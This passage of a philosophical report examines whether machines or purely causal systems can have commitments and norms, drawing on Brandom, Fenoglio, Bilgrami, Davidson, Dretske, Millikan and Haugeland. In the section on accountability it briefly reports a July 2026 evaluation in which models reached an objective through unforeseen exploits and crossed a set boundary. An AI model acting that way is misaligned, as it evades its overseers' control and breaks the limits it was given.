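However, people can be irrational in what they acknowledge, as when someone acknowledges that the sky is red but refuses to acknowledge that it isn't blue. So Laurier suggests starting from requirements on acts of acknowledgement. On one version of his proposal, acknowledging p "rationally requires" acknowledging q if and only if nobody could be committed to p, and entitled to it all things considered, without also being entitled to q all things considered. He adds that we could instead take these requirements as basic and use them to explain entitlement.

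This proposal creates a problem for Brandom, who hoped to explain intentional states and acts in terms of commitments, because acknowledging something is already an intentional act. He could reply that commitments are normative because they make people responsible for defending what they say, and people can fail to do that. This seems right, but it supports Laurier's emphasis on what people do. Brandom's later work may be closer to Laurier's view. In *Reasoning and Representing*, he begins his minimal model of the practice with acts of asserting and denying, which express attitudes of accepting and rejecting, and he lists relations of implication separately.

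### What wiring leaves open

If a commitment is a status within a practice, nobody can tell whether a machine has one by looking only at its circuits. A banknote and a perfect forgery may be physically alike, but only the banknote is money. Wiring alone therefore can't give a machine commitments, but the lack of a brain doesn't rule them out either. In a lecture on intentionality, Brandom describes skilful activity, such as a predator stalking prey or a builder constructing a house, as a cycle of acting, checking the result and acting again. He adds that we can often analyse a complex ability as an algorithm that combines simpler, reliable responses. If keeping score is such an ability, a machine might be able to do it.

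To have commitments, a machine would need both a place in the practice in which people hold one another to their claims and the abilities that the practice requires. Someone could decide to treat a parrot's squawks as claims, but that would be a mistake, because the parrot couldn't defend or withdraw them.

Schlangen, a computational linguist, concentrates on the abilities. He distinguishes "norm conformance" from "norm participation", much as this report distinguishes conforming to a norm from following one. An image-captioning model learns to output "there is a tiger" when given a picture of a tiger, and it conforms to a norm to the extent that its captions are right. A person who says "There is a tiger" can also treat the norm as a reason for what she said, and others can challenge her, for example by pointing out that the animal is only Schlangen's large tabby cat. She can also question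 the norm itself by asking who says that people should talk this way.

Such corrections are common. Schlangen cites a study of children between a year and eighteen months old in which about half of their attempts to communicate led to some kind of repair, the linguists' term for fixing a misunderstanding. Another study, of adults speaking various languages, found an attempt at repair about once every 1.4 minutes. Schlangen doubts that a system could become accurate enough never to need correcting, because the training data is unlikely to contain a single set of correct norms for a word like "weed".

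Schlangen was writing about the systems of 2022. Chatbots now routinely respond to challenges, give reasons and revise their answers, so it is harder to say that they lack the abilities he describes. But he also says that a system cannot "suffer the consequences" of what it says, and improving its conversational abilities would not change that.

Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that someone can undertake a commitment only within a practice where others can challenge and sanction them. He considers exchanges between people and language models one-sided because only people enforce standards of correctness, only people are accountable, and a model's output counts for something only if people take it up. On his view, a model that makes up a reference has not broken a commitment, because it had none. Fenoglio doesn't think more capable models would change this, since his criterion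 is "not behavioral but positional" and no behaviour could show that a system meets it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines the required position.

Fenoglio is right that we can't infer a status from behaviour alone, but his argument doesn't show that capability is irrelevant. Capability matters to whether we *should* give something that status. We hold older children to their word, but not babies, because older children can understand a challenge and respond to it. If a machine could do everything that makes it appropriate to hold a person to her word, Fenoglio would need to explain why we shouldn't hold the machine to its word too.

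Fenoglio also says that conventions arising among interacting models are not norms unless people take them up at some stage. Brandom's account doesn't obviously support this. Human communities have no outside assessors, and their members' assessments of one another are supposed to be enough. If machines really did assess one another, it is unclear why a person would also have to be involved. Fenoglio denies that machines assess one another, but then his case depends on what machines can do as well as on their position.

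### Who answers for a system's words

Schlangen thinks that organisations must take responsibility for the "commitments" their systems seem to make. Suppose a chatbot on the draper's website tells a customer that the scarlet cloth won't run in the wash, but it does and turns his shirts pink. On Schlangen's view, the customer should be able to hold the draper to what the chatbot said, even though she never said it or believed it.

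Fenoglio takes the same view of systems that act with little supervision. He discusses an incident in July 2026 in which models in an evaluation reached a narrow objective through a chain of exploits nobody had foreseen. He holds that people remained accountable, even though they had temporarily lost control, because they had set the objective, the permissions and the boundary the models crossed.

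But an organisation can answer for a system without this showing that the system has no commitments of its own. If a human assistant had told the customer that the cloth wouldn't run, the draper might still owe the customer a refund, but the assistant would also have been committed to what he said. He could apologise, and the draper could stop letting him advise customers. We need a separate argument to show that nothing similar could be true of a chatbot.

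One-sided accountability may be enough to get the customer his refund, but it doesn't always provide the reasons he could have demanded from a person. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine Lucie, whose bank turns down her mortgage application because an AI system has given her a credit score of 550. When she asks why she got that score, the bank shows her the network's calculations and explains that its designers trained it on millions of old cases, but it can't tell her which facts about her led to the score. In Brandom's terms, the bank can take on the commitment that Lucie is a bad risk. It could perhaps defend its entitlement by showing that the system is usually right, much as the draper could vouch for her parrot. But because the bank can't give Lucie the reasons for her own score, she has nothing specific to dispute.

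## The argument that nothing purely causal could have a commitment

On Brandom's view, a system could acquire commitments by joining a practice in which people hold one another to what they say. But joining would be no help to a purely causal system if such a system couldn't have commitments at all. Philosophers who doubt that it could usually start from the contrast between norms and causes. Their arguments may support any of three theses, which people often run together:

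- **Indefinability:** nobody can define "commitment", or any other normative word, in purely causal terms.
- **Non-identity:** being committed is not identical with any causal property, even one that scientists have yet to discover.
- **Exclusion:** nothing that has a complete causal description has commitments.

Each thesis is stronger than the one before it and needs its own argument. Being committed might be a causal property even if our word "commitment" doesn't describe it in causal terms, just as water is H₂O even though the word "water" doesn't describe it in chemical terms. Non-identity denies that being committed is a causal property, but it doesn't imply Exclusion. A banknote can be made entirely of paper even though, as the perfect forgery showed, being money is not identical with any property that a chemist could find in it.

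Exclusion is also ambiguous, because a causal description can be complete in two senses. In the first, it leaves out no truth about the thing it describes. If a thing has such a description, and being committed is not a causal property, then the thing has no commitments. But nobody has shown that people have such a description. In the second, it accounts for everything the thing *does*, which is all the definition of a causal system requires. Exclusion therefore has to be true in the second sense to threaten the claim that people have commitments.

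### Moore's open question

Bilgrami argues for Non-identity with what he calls a pincer. One arm comes from the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who argued in 1903 that "good" has no definition in natural terms. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether something pleasant is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. But we can sensibly ask this, and Moore thought the same would be true of any other natural definition. In Bilgrami's version, someone who has all the dispositions to do something, such as get up at six, can still sensibly ask whether he ought to do it.

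This question doesn't separate commitments from dispositions as well as it seems to. The nephew who is committed to poisoning his uncle can also ask whether he ought to do it. If an open question proved a difference, his commitment would differ from an "ought" too. But Bilgrami calls commitments "internal oughts", so he would do better to ask whether someone with certain dispositions is *committed*. That question is open about the man who reliably gets up at six, since he may just be a light sleeper. It is hardly open if we add that he would see sleeping in as his failure, accept his friend's criticism and try to do better, because Bilgrami says that this readiness is enough for commitment. Bilgrami can reply that we closed the question only by using the words "failure" and "criticism".

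Saying that someone is committed may be normative in one sense, even if the nephew's case suggests that it isn't normative at all. In *What does intentional normativism require?*, Laurier distinguishes normative force from normative subject-matter. A judgement has normative *force* if it can't be true unless somebody is obliged or permitted to do something, or has a reason to do it. "You ought to pay" has normative force. "Ann believes that you ought to pay" doesn't, because Ann may be wrong, but it has a normative *subject-matter*, since we can't fully explain what Ann believes without explaining "ought". Likewise, to call the nephew committed may be to describe his relation to an "ought" without endorsing it. Laurier thinks that such judgements could challenge a naturalist as much as judgements with normative force do.

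Open questions may also have nothing to do with norms. Baker, in *Intuitions about Disagreement Do Not Support the Normativity of Meaning*, points out that two people could know everything about a human being's conception, birth and first words, and still disagree about when the person began to exist. They could also agree that the Pope is an unmarried man and disagree about whether he is a bachelor. Baker attributes this to our ability to use a concept well without being able to analyse it, just as we can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules of grammar. A correct analysis could therefore still leave a question that seems open, which weakens the case even for Indefinability.

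Baker prefers a test from the philosopher R. M. Hare. A missionary lands on an island of cannibals who, like him, use "good" to recommend and reward things, but apply it to enslaving rivals and collecting skulls. We naturally think that they mean the same as he does by "good" and disagree with him about what is good. But if they called everything green "red", we would think their word "red" meant green. Baker argues that "meaning" doesn't behave like "good" in such cases. "Committed" doesn't seem to either. If the islanders called people "committed" whenever those people had a habit they wouldn't mind losing, we would translate the word as "accustomed". This fits Laurier's distinction, since calling someone committed does not recommend what she is committed to.

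### Frege's puzzle

Moore's argument works only against definitions, and most naturalists today don't offer one. They say that we might *discover* that commitments are dispositions, as astronomers discovered that the evening star, Hesperus, is the morning star, Phosphorus. Both are the planet Venus. The other arm of the pincer is for this reply, and it comes from the German logician Gottlob Frege. The whole argument runs like this:

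1. If commitments are dispositions by definition, it is pointless to ask whether someone with the right dispositions is committed. It isn't pointless, so the definition fails.
2. If the identity is instead a discovery, someone who hasn't heard of it can deny it without contradicting herself.
3. She would contradict herself if the word "commitment" did nothing but refer to those dispositions, because she would be denying that they are themselves. So the word also has a *sense*, a way of picking out what it refers to.
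4. This sense expresses either a natural property or a property that is not natural.
5. If the property is not natural, naturalism is false.
6. If the property is natural, the naturalist is once again saying what "commitment" means in natural terms, and Moore's question applies again.

In the symposium on Bilgrami's book, Normore questions step 3. He doubts that names must have senses for someone to deny an identity between them coherently. Some philosophers explain the coherence by the different causal routes through which a person acquired the two names, or by the different symbols that represent them in her mind. Bilgrami answers that she usually knows nothing about those routes or symbols, so if they distinguished her thoughts, she would not know what she was thinking, even though nothing was wrong with her. Bilgrami's worry is reasonable, but it makes the pincer depend on a disputed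 theory of names.

Bilgrami has a further argument that normative words have a sense. If "good" only referred to some property, we might have been wrong every time we called something good, and have spent our lives pursuing "fool's good", as prospectors pursue fool's gold. He finds this absurd. Normore finds such a mistake easier to imagine about goodness than about heat, because people disagree more about what is good. Bilgrami replies that disagreement shows that some of our judgements are wrong, not that all of them could be. He adds that our use of "good" depends on features such as its power to motivate us, which we can't dismiss as superficial the way we dismiss the glitter of gold. The same seems true of commitments. If physiologists found that the people we call committed had no pattern of brain activity in common, we wouldn't conclude that none of them had ever been committed.

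Baldwin finds that even if normative words have a sense, the step from sense to property is ambiguous. The claim that "commitment" does not express a natural property could mean that the word doesn't describe the property in natural terms, or that the property itself isn't natural. Naturalism is false only if the property itself isn't natural. People can coherently deny that commitment is identical to a natural property, but this shows at most that they don't think of it in natural terms. Similarly, a cook can think of heat as whatever makes a pan hurt to touch without thinking of it as the motion of molecules, even though that is what heat is.

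So a concept may be irreducible even if the property it picks out is reducible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard takes this view of meaning, holding that the concept is normative but the property is not. Wedgwood also allows that norms could be part of our concept of meaning without being part of what meaning is.

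Bilgrami responds with a principle he takes from the philosopher W. V. Quine, that if we can't say what exists without using a term, we should accept that something corresponds to it. Since we can't do without normative terms, he sees no deep difference between Baldwin's two readings.

But a term can be indispensable without naming anything extra. Suppose a traveller knows that her train leaves on the ninth of May. She won't set off for the station until she also realises that it leaves *today*. No date could replace that thought, even though "today" and "the ninth of May" name the same day.

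Bilgrami might answer with his example of a chemist who sees H₂O where a thirsty person sees an opportunity to drink. He says they see different properties in the same place. He is right about this example, because H₂O can exist without being an opportunity to drink, as when it is steam. But we don't know whether every pattern of dispositions could likewise exist without a commitment. The pincer was supposed to show that commitments and dispositions can't be the same, but it leaves Non-identity open.

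### Can causal systems have commitments anyway?

Even a successful pincer would not establish Exclusion. Bilgrami says the pincer shows only that beliefs and desires, if norms are essential to them, should not also count as dispositions. He doesn't accept Exclusion himself. He thinks it makes perfectly good sense to say that someone's commitment caused her to act, and he also thinks we could not be agents without a large enough brain of the kind we have.

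He does think that "cause" has a special meaning here, because a commitment can fail to produce the right action without making us doubt the connection between them. Normore objects that ordinary causes can also fail to produce their effects. Suppose someone hides radioactive material under your bed, connects a Geiger counter to a bomb, and the counter clicks often enough to set the bomb off. The device caused your death, although an identical one might never have gone off. This seems a good reason to think that an ordinary cause need not guarantee its effect. The woman at the wedding is special in how she responds to having eaten the lamb, and that doesn't require a special kind of causation.

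#### Davidson's physical events

Davidson developed a position on which the mind is physical but resists reduction. He called it anomalous monism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* explains that he combined three principles:

- Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
- Whenever one event causes another, a strict law covers them, meaning a law with no exceptions.
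- No strict law allows us to predict or explain mental events *as mental*.

These principles seem inconsistent. Suppose the woman's thought that killing is wrong causes her hand to push a plate away. There must then be a strict law covering the thought and the movement, but there are no strict laws about thoughts. Davidson answers that a law covers an event under some descriptions and not others. The thought must therefore also have a description that a strict law can use. Since only physics is likely to have a complete system of strict laws, that description must be physical. So the thought is a physical event, although no law connects thoughts of that kind with physical events of any one kind.

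The argument depends on a difference between causing and explaining. If a bomb destroys a bridge, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day, then the most newsworthy event of the day destroyed the bridge. But describing the explosion that way doesn't explain why the bridge fell. Similarly, a physicist and a friend could describe the same event in the woman's life, and only the friend's description would make her refusal look reasonable.

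Davidson's argument is about events, so it applies directly when the woman remembers her principle or reproaches herself. A commitment is a lasting state, so we would need a further step to apply the argument to it. Davidson's principle about strict laws is also open to doubt. Normore, for example, finds it hard to see what laws have to do with causation. But anyone who wants to resist Exclusion needs only Davidson's claim that an event can be wholly physical and also have a description, in terms of reasons, that no physical law contains.

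The main objection, which PhilPapers' *anomalous monism and mental causation* states briefly, is that mental events then cause things only because of their physical properties. If someone burns a love letter to keep warm, the letter heats the room because it is paper, and its message makes no difference. Perhaps the woman's thought likewise moves her hand only because of its electrical properties, and not because it is about killing. Davidson can reply that events cause other events however we describe them, but many critics want to know which of an event's properties matter to what it causes. The objection is serious for anyone who thinks that people follow norms and don't merely conform to them. But it doesn't support Exclusion, because it concerns what the woman's commitment can cause, not whether she has one.

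#### Supervenience

Davidson also held that the mental supervenes on the physical, so that two events with all the same physical properties have all the same mental properties. Supervenience doesn't imply reduction. Moore, for example, thought goodness supervenes on natural properties without being a natural property itself. Baldwin, who agrees with him, calls supervenience a requirement of consistency.

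Suppose that commitments supervene on physical facts, including facts about a person's past and surroundings. An exact copy of the woman, with the same past and surroundings, would then share her commitment to not eating meat. The physical facts would determine that she is committed, so having a complete physical description can't prevent something from having commitments.

Bilgrami neither accepts nor denies that norms supervene on natural facts. He thinks nobody can assess the claim, because norms appear only from an agent's point of view and natural facts, as science studies them, only from a spectator's. He holds that nobody can take both points of view at once, just as someone who is predicting what she will do is not at the same time deciding what to do. Normore objects that helping people usually requires both points of view. In his example, a volunteer sees that you aren't getting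 enough calories, works out that you are fifteen minutes away if she drives and ten if her partner does, and brings you a meal. Bilgrami says she switches between the two points of view. But if she can switch, she can also remember what she saw from each, and so she can ask whether two physically identical people could differ in what they were committed to.

Supervenience doesn't explain much by itself, however. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009) points out that, in the case of meaning, we also need a principle specifying which underlying facts determine which meanings. Without one, we could match them up "in any old way". Similarly, we may be confident that the woman's brain, past and surroundings determine what she is committed to without knowing why they determine those commitments rather than others.

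#### The human case

One can also reject Exclusion without a theory of how the mind relates to the body. If human bodies work entirely by cause and effect, Exclusion implies that nobody has ever been committed to anything. Its defender could exempt people from the causal order, but Moore's question and Frege's puzzle are about words and thoughts, and they give us no evidence that causation is interrupted in anyone's brain. The defender could instead accept that nobody has commitments, but that would be a strange conclusion to draw from an argument about the nature of commitments, since people are our clearest examples of things that have them.

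### Do the norms come from our aims?

All these replies to Exclusion allow that norms may be essential to thought. David Papineau denies that they are in *Normativity and Judgement*, a symposium by Papineau and Tanney (1999). He accepts that there are truths about how people ought to judge, but thinks they all derive from the moral or personal value we attach to having true beliefs. If you want your car to go fast, you ought to tune it well, but it doesn't follow that speed is a normative property, and Papineau says the same of truth. On his view, we can explain what a belief is about without mentioning norms, for example by what it indicates or how it helps actions succeed.

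Papineau gives two examples of people who avoid the truth. An elderly man avoids evidence about his real chance of getting cancer because knowing it would upset him. An adolescent learns that people with an inflated opinion of themselves tend to be happier and more successful, so he looks for evidence that flatters him. If norms of truth were part of what it is to have a belief, both would be violating one, even if other considerations outweighed it. Papineau can't see that they are violating anything. He thinks opponents who insist otherwise have to say where this special norm comes from and why anyone should care about it. These opponents also have trouble accounting for small children and many animals, who seem to have beliefs but don't seem to observe any norms of judgement.

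The examples threaten Bilgrami and Millar less than they first appear to. The people in both examples manage what evidence they will come across. Papineau notes that neither refuses to adjust his beliefs to evidence he already has, and doubts that anyone could deliberately refuse to. The commitments Millar describes concern what goes with a belief once someone has it. The elderly man may be free to avoid his doctor, but if he believes that his chance of cancer is low, he still seems wrong to believe that it is also high.

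In *Against Content Normativity*, Glüer and Wikforss (2009) also deny that norms are essential to the content of thoughts. They reject both the view that norms determine what a thought is about and the view that "oughts" follow from what it is about. Their opponents often argue that if it is correct to apply "green" only to green things, speakers ought to do so. Glüer and Wikforss reply that such conditions of correctness are "normatively innocent" because they only divide uses of the word into true and false ones.

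The norm is also hard to state. If speakers ought to apply "green" to everything green, no one could comply, because there are too many green things. If they ought to apply it *only* to green things, they could comply by never using the word. And if a woman ought to believe that it is raining only if it is, the norm gives her little guidance, because she must already have made up her mind about the rain to know whether her belief is permitted.

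If these philosophers are right, a causal system could have beliefs without commitments, so the puzzle about causal systems would not apply to everything that thinks. But they have not explained the norms that remain. Papineau says he once thought "you ought to do X" followed from "you want Y" and "X is necessary for Y". Broome persuaded him that it doesn't, so he still has an "ought" to explain. He also admits that moral value is puzzling, though he thinks it is equally puzzling for everyone.

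It is also unclear what adopting truth as an aim requires. If wanting the truth is enough, the norm should lapse whenever someone stops wanting it. But a scientist who rounds up a result because, at that moment, she would rather go home than get it right has still fallen short of her own standards. Papineau could say that truth in science has a moral value that doesn't depend on what she wants at the time. That would explain why she ought not to have rounded up the result, but it applies equally to a colleague who cares nothing for accuracy. Unlike the colleague, she holds herself to the standard, and this looks like a commitment of the kind we were trying to explain.

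### What the argument rules out

These arguments give us some reason not to *define* commitment as a list of causes and behaviours. Someone who says that "commitment" just means returning to a habit after an interruption is talking about something else, as the smoker's craving showed. But the arguments leave open whether commitments are in fact some causal property, and they give us no reason to think that causal systems lack commitments.

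They don't settle the case of the dog who leaves the food alone either. If Sellars is right that reward and punishment could explain the woman's conduct too, we can't deny the dog a commitment merely because she was trained. We would have to point to something she lacks, such as the ability to see taking the food as wrong when nobody is there to scold her. Nor can we say she is committed just because causal systems *can* be. We would need to know which causal differences between the dog, the woman and the thermostat determine whether something has a norm.

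## Whether information or biological function can supply the norm

If causal differences determine whether something has a norm, those differences may lie in what its inner states mean. A state that means something can be wrong, and being wrong is one way of failing to meet a standard. But it is hard to see how a state's meaning could affect what happens inside a machine.

### The paradox of mechanical reason

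The philosopher John Haugeland turned this difficulty into a dilemma in *Artificial Intelligence: The Very Idea* (1985), and called it the paradox of mechanical reason. Suppose reasoning is manipulating meaningful symbols according to rational rules. If whatever manipulates the symbols attends to their meanings, it doesn't seem to be mechanical, because meanings don't exert physical forces. If it ignores their meanings, it doesn't seem to be reasoning, because whether a step is reasonable depends on what the symbols mean.

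Haugeland (1981) had already described a related problem in *Semantic engines*. A particle obeys the laws of physics without choice or difficulty, whereas people often have to work at being reasonable. This suggests that something in the head understands the rules of reason and applies them as well as it can. But that something would be a little person, or homunculus, and we would then have to explain how it thinks.

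The computational answer is to find rules that mention only the shapes of symbols but never lead from truth to falsehood. Suppose a machine keeps a list of sentences, which so far has two lines:

1. P
2. P > Q

The machine has one rule. If the list contains a string, and also contains that string followed by ">" and a second string, the machine adds the second string. So it adds "Q". *Representation in classical computational theories* explains that the physical form of the symbols lets a machine do this, by retrieving the matching line and writing a new one.

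Now let "P" mean that the stew contains lamb, and "Q" that the woman should leave it. Let ">" mean "if … then" in the logician's sense, so that line 2 is false only if P is true and Q is false. If both lines are true, Q must be true, since otherwise line 2 would be false. The rule is therefore truth-preserving, meaning that if every line on the list is true, any line the rule adds is true too. A machine that starts with truths and has only rules of this kind will never write down a falsehood. In Haugeland's words, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself".

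The machine also avoids the regress in Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", because its rule is part of how it works rather than another premise it has to accept.

### Preserving truth and answering to it

This answer explains how a mechanism could reliably take the steps that a good reasoner takes, but it doesn't follow that the mechanism's steps are subject to a standard of truth. If we read ">" as "or", the lines mean that the stew contains lamb, and that either it contains lamb or the woman should leave it. Both could be true while Q is false, so the same rule can lead from truth to falsehood. We changed the standard by changing the interpretation, without changing anything inside the machine.

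Haugeland imagines a machine that prints "= 5 = 1 ÷". On one way of decoding the machine's fifteen symbols, this string means 9 ÷ 9 = 8, and on another it means 1 + 1 = 2. There are more than a trillion possible codes, even if we only shuffle the symbols' usual meanings. Haugeland thinks we should prefer a code that makes the machine's outputs true, because such codes are very rare and because they let us use the machine to learn about numbers. This is a good reason to deny that the choice is arbitrary, but it is our reason, and the machine prints the same strings whichever code we choose.

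The word "form" may obscure this gap. In *Two Concepts of "Form" and the So-Called Computational Theory of Mind*, Kuczynski points out that "form" can refer to a symbol's syntax or to its physical shape, and argues that the computational theory fails on either reading. The ambiguity matters even if one doesn't accept that conclusion. The machine's circuits respond to a mark's physical shape, but something else determines whether the mark means "if" or "or".

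Suppose somebody typed line 1 by mistake, and the stew contains only lentils. The machine still adds Q. A reasoner who answers to the truth would withdraw the conclusion on learning about the lentils. Haugeland expects a system to remove incompatibilities if we are to make sense of its outputs, and we could give the machine a rule for deleting one of any two lines that contradict each other. But a machine with this rule could keep its list consistent even if every line were false.

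A chess program raises a further problem, because more than one standard applies to it. It may have a rule of thumb never to trade its queen for a pawn, even though a queen sacrifice is occasionally brilliant. Haugeland notes that such a program can follow its rules of thumb perfectly and still make many mistakes in the game. We can say that it met one standard and not the other, but so far we have no grounds for calling either standard the program's own.

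Haugeland later suggested, in 2002, that meaning enters at a more basic level: we can make sense of a computer as executing a program only if we see its processor as responding to the program's instructions as meaningful. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) objects that executing instructions is purely causal and requires no understanding of a rule. This seems right about the processor, and if so, the standard for the machine's steps has to come from somewhere else.

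### Broken clocks and weak hearts

Wheeler (2008) makes a similar point about clocks in *God's Machines*, a study of Descartes on machines and minds. A broken clock obeys the laws of mechanics just as a working one does. To say what is wrong with it, we have to mention its function, which is to tell the time. The clock has this function because its maker intended it to, but hearts also have a function, and no human designed them.

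According to Wheeler, Descartes wavered about where the standard for a living body comes from. Sometimes he treated it as a label an observer attaches. A patient with dropsy has a dry throat but doesn't need a drink, and on this view, calling her body disordered adds nothing to the facts about it. But Descartes also thought that God had designed the body, which suggests that God's intentions set the standard. Many recent philosophers have looked for something in nature to replace the designer. Bilgrami's pincer doesn't rule this out, since it leaves open whether a commitment could be a causal property.

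A replacement that accounts for malfunction may still not account for commitment. A heart can fail to pump properly, but nobody thinks it is committed to pumping. A standard applies to the heart, but the heart doesn't hold itself to that standard. The woman's standard applies to her when she eats the lamb, and she holds herself to it when she blames herself the next morning.

### Dretske on information

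The American philosopher Fred Dretske defined information so strictly that it can't be false. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal r carries the information that s is F only if

P(s is F | r, k) = 1,

where k is what the receiver already knows, and k alone would leave the probability below 1. The thermostat with the faulty sensor reads 20 when the room is at 18. By this definition its reading doesn't carry the false information that the room is at 20. It carries no such information, and a person who knew about the fault could use the reading to learn that the room is at 18.

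Dretske thought that a state can be wrong only if it has the function of carrying information. A sensor has this function if somebody installed it to indicate the temperature, so it is wrong when it reads 20 degrees in a colder room. To explain error without a designer, Dretske needed states that have such functions naturally.

Fred Dretske's 1986 paper "Misrepresentation" discusses sea bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets line the bacteria up with the earth's magnetic field, and they swim towards magnetic north, which is also down, away from the surface oxygen that would kill them. Bacteria in the southern hemisphere have their magnets the other way round. If someone moves a northern bacterium to the southern hemisphere, it swims up to the surface and dies.

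The magnet was in error if its function is to indicate where to find water without oxygen. But its function may be only to indicate magnetic north, which it does equally well in both hemispheres. In that case, it made no error and the bacterium was unlucky. Dretske didn't think the example could settle which function the magnet has, and he concluded that clear cases of error require creatures that can learn. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he argued that an inner state acquires the function of indicating something when learning gives it control over behaviour *because* it indicates that thing.

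The dog fits this account quite well. Some state of her brain indicates that her owner is in the room. Because it indicates this, scolding and praise gave it control over whether she takes the food. If a coat on a chair now triggers the state, it is wrong, whether or not anyone is there to interpret her. She may even learn to ignore coats. But her error is about where her owner is. The account provides a standard of accuracy for one of her inner states, but no standard by which taking the food would be wrong.

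### Millikan on selection

Ruth Millikan, another American philosopher, derives functions from history. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), she argued that hearts have the function of pumping blood because earlier hearts pumped blood and because their doing so helps explain why hearts exist today. A function in this sense is not a disposition, because something can have a function it rarely performs. Very few sperm fertilise an egg, but fertilising eggs is still their function. Functions can therefore survive failure even better than commitments can, because a commitment requires trying to do better after a failure and a function does not.

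According to Millikan, the magnet represents whatever its direction must correspond to for the parts of the bacterium that use it to do their job in the way that helped its ancestors survive. Swimming helped those ancestors when it took them to oxygen-free water, and magnetic north was of no use to them in itself. The magnet therefore represents the direction of oxygen-free water, and it misrepresents that direction in the southern hemisphere.

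In a 1990 paper, Millikan used hoverflies to answer Kripke's sceptic. When a male hoverfly sees a female, he turns to intercept her, and the angle of his turn depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. Everything hoverflies have done so far fits this rule, but it also fits quus-like rules that make an exception for some speed no fly has met. Millikan replies that the rule a fly is supposed to conform to is the one that explains how his ancestors caught females. An exception that never came into play does not help explain their success. This reply is strong because it singles out one rule and allows a fly to break it, without appealing to what a fly would do under ideal conditions.

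Her reliance on history raises a problem in a case Davidson imagined, where lightning strikes a swamp and produces, by chance, an exact physical copy of him. The copy has no ancestors, so on Millikan's view its heart has no function and its brain states mean nothing. She accepts this, but it is harder to accept about a chance copy of the woman. That copy would turn down lamb, feel ashamed if she ever ate it, and ask about the menu next time.

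Even for creatures with the right history, selection supplies only a standard that applies to them. The bacterium in the wrong hemisphere does nothing resembling noticing a failure. If its descendants come to have magnets that suit the south, it will be because the badly equipped ones died, not because any of them corrected itself. People's biological functions can also diverge from their commitments. A couple who decide not to have children leave some of their organs' functions unperformed, but they have nothing to blame themselves for.

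Millikan can also answer the objection that selection could not explain a norm as recent as the woman's, since refusing meat probably didn't help her ancestors. A chameleon's skin may have the function of matching a surface on which no chameleon has ever sat, because the mechanism that colours it has the general function of matching it to whatever is underneath. The mechanisms by which people learn and deliberate might likewise give new functions to the intentions they produce. But something can have a function without being committed to performing it, as is true of both the chameleon's skin and a heart.

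Evolution may be more useful for helping to explain how there came to be creatures who can have norms than for supplying those norms. Jurjako's *Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View* (2024) draws on evolutionary theory, cognitive science and game theory, but bases normative reasons on the practical natures of rational individuals and their interactions with others. If he is right, a person's norms need not come from natural selection.

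### Norms from staying alive

A third group of philosophers bases function on what a living thing is doing now. On the organisational account that Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno published in 2009, a heart has the function of pumping because its pumping helps to maintain the body, which maintains the heart. If the heart stops, the body dies, and so does the heart. This mutual dependence gives the heart a standard without a designer or a history of selection, so the heart of Davidson's copy would acquire a function soon after the lightning struck. The thermostat doesn't depend on its own work in this way, since it would last just as long in a room at 15 degrees.

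Mark Bickhard, an American philosopher and psychologist, compares a candle flame with a bacterium. The flame's heat keeps it burning by melting wax and drawing in air, but the flame can't do anything when the wax runs low. A bacterium keeps swimming while the sugar concentration around it rises, and tumbles into a new direction when the concentration falls. It also swims towards saccharin, which doesn't feed it. This is a mistake relative to the bacterium's own needs, whatever anyone else wants from it.

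Ezequiel Di Paolo, who works on theories of life and mind, noticed that survival alone is an all-or-nothing standard, by which a living thing cannot be doing badly while it is still alive. In a 2005 paper, he added a requirement he calls adaptivity, the capacity of a living thing to respond when it nears the limits of what it can survive, and to move away from them.

An adaptive organism comes closer to holding itself to a standard than a heart does, because it responds when its own condition worsens. Bickhard thinks a creature that represents the world must also be able to detect its own errors, by anticipating how an interaction will go and adjusting when it goes differently. The dog can do this. She runs to the door when she hears a car, finds that nobody has come, and goes back to her basket. So something can be an error *for the dog*, which neither Dretske's account nor Millikan's requires.

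Survival is the wrong source for many human norms. Someone on a hunger strike risks her life for a cause, and she may fail by her own standard if she eats. An account that derives every norm from staying alive would have to count the meal as a success.

Defenders of the approach can reply that habits and ways of life also maintain themselves and have norms of their own. The woman's vegetarianism affects where she shops, what she cooks and which friends she eats with, and this makes it easier for her to remain a vegetarian. But a smoker's addiction also maintains itself, and it doesn't commit her to smoking. So we can't tell a commitment from an addiction by asking whether a pattern maintains itself.

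### Giving a damn

Haugeland came to believe that getting things right or wrong requires someone who cares which it is. He used chess to explain this in "Truth and Rule-Following", an essay in his collection *Having Thought* (1998). In his view, chess players must be able to tell legal moves from illegal ones and must refuse to tolerate the illegal ones. Suppose a player sees that her opponent's bishop has moved from a white square to a black one, which the rules don't allow. She looks again in case she misread the board, and asks whether someone knocked the piece. If her opponent made the move, she tells him to take it back. If pieces kept turning up on impossible squares whatever she did, she would have to give up and admit that they weren't playing chess.

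Haugeland and Pagondiotis's 2006 interview, *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*, applies the idea to science. Haugeland asks how anything could have "original intentionality", which means being about something without getting that meaning from anything else. A diagram lacks it because its meaning comes from people. He argues that something can be about the world only if it can get the world wrong. Scientific theories can be wrong because they rule out some experimental results, and because scientists work to resolve the conflict when such a result turns up. Someone who didn't care about these conflicts couldn't be a scientist.

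He distinguishes this ordinary responsibility from a deeper kind, which is facing the possibility of having to abandon the whole theory. The woman shows the ordinary kind when she asks about the menu before the next wedding. She would need the deeper kind if she came to doubt that killing animals is wrong and had to consider giving up her norm. The deeper kind seems a plausible demand on a commitment to *reasons*, because someone who would keep her rule whatever she learned about animals is attached to the rule rather than to the reasons for it.

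Haugeland is confident that computational machines can't take responsibility in this way. The moon "follows" a rule only in the sense that its orbit fits one. Computers can carry out whatever rules we give them, but only people can choose whether to follow their rules. One program may block another, but the machine can't refuse to run whichever program has the highest priority. Haugeland calls it "absurd, and even vile" to suggest that someone who disobeys an order on grounds of conscience is likewise running a program of higher priority.

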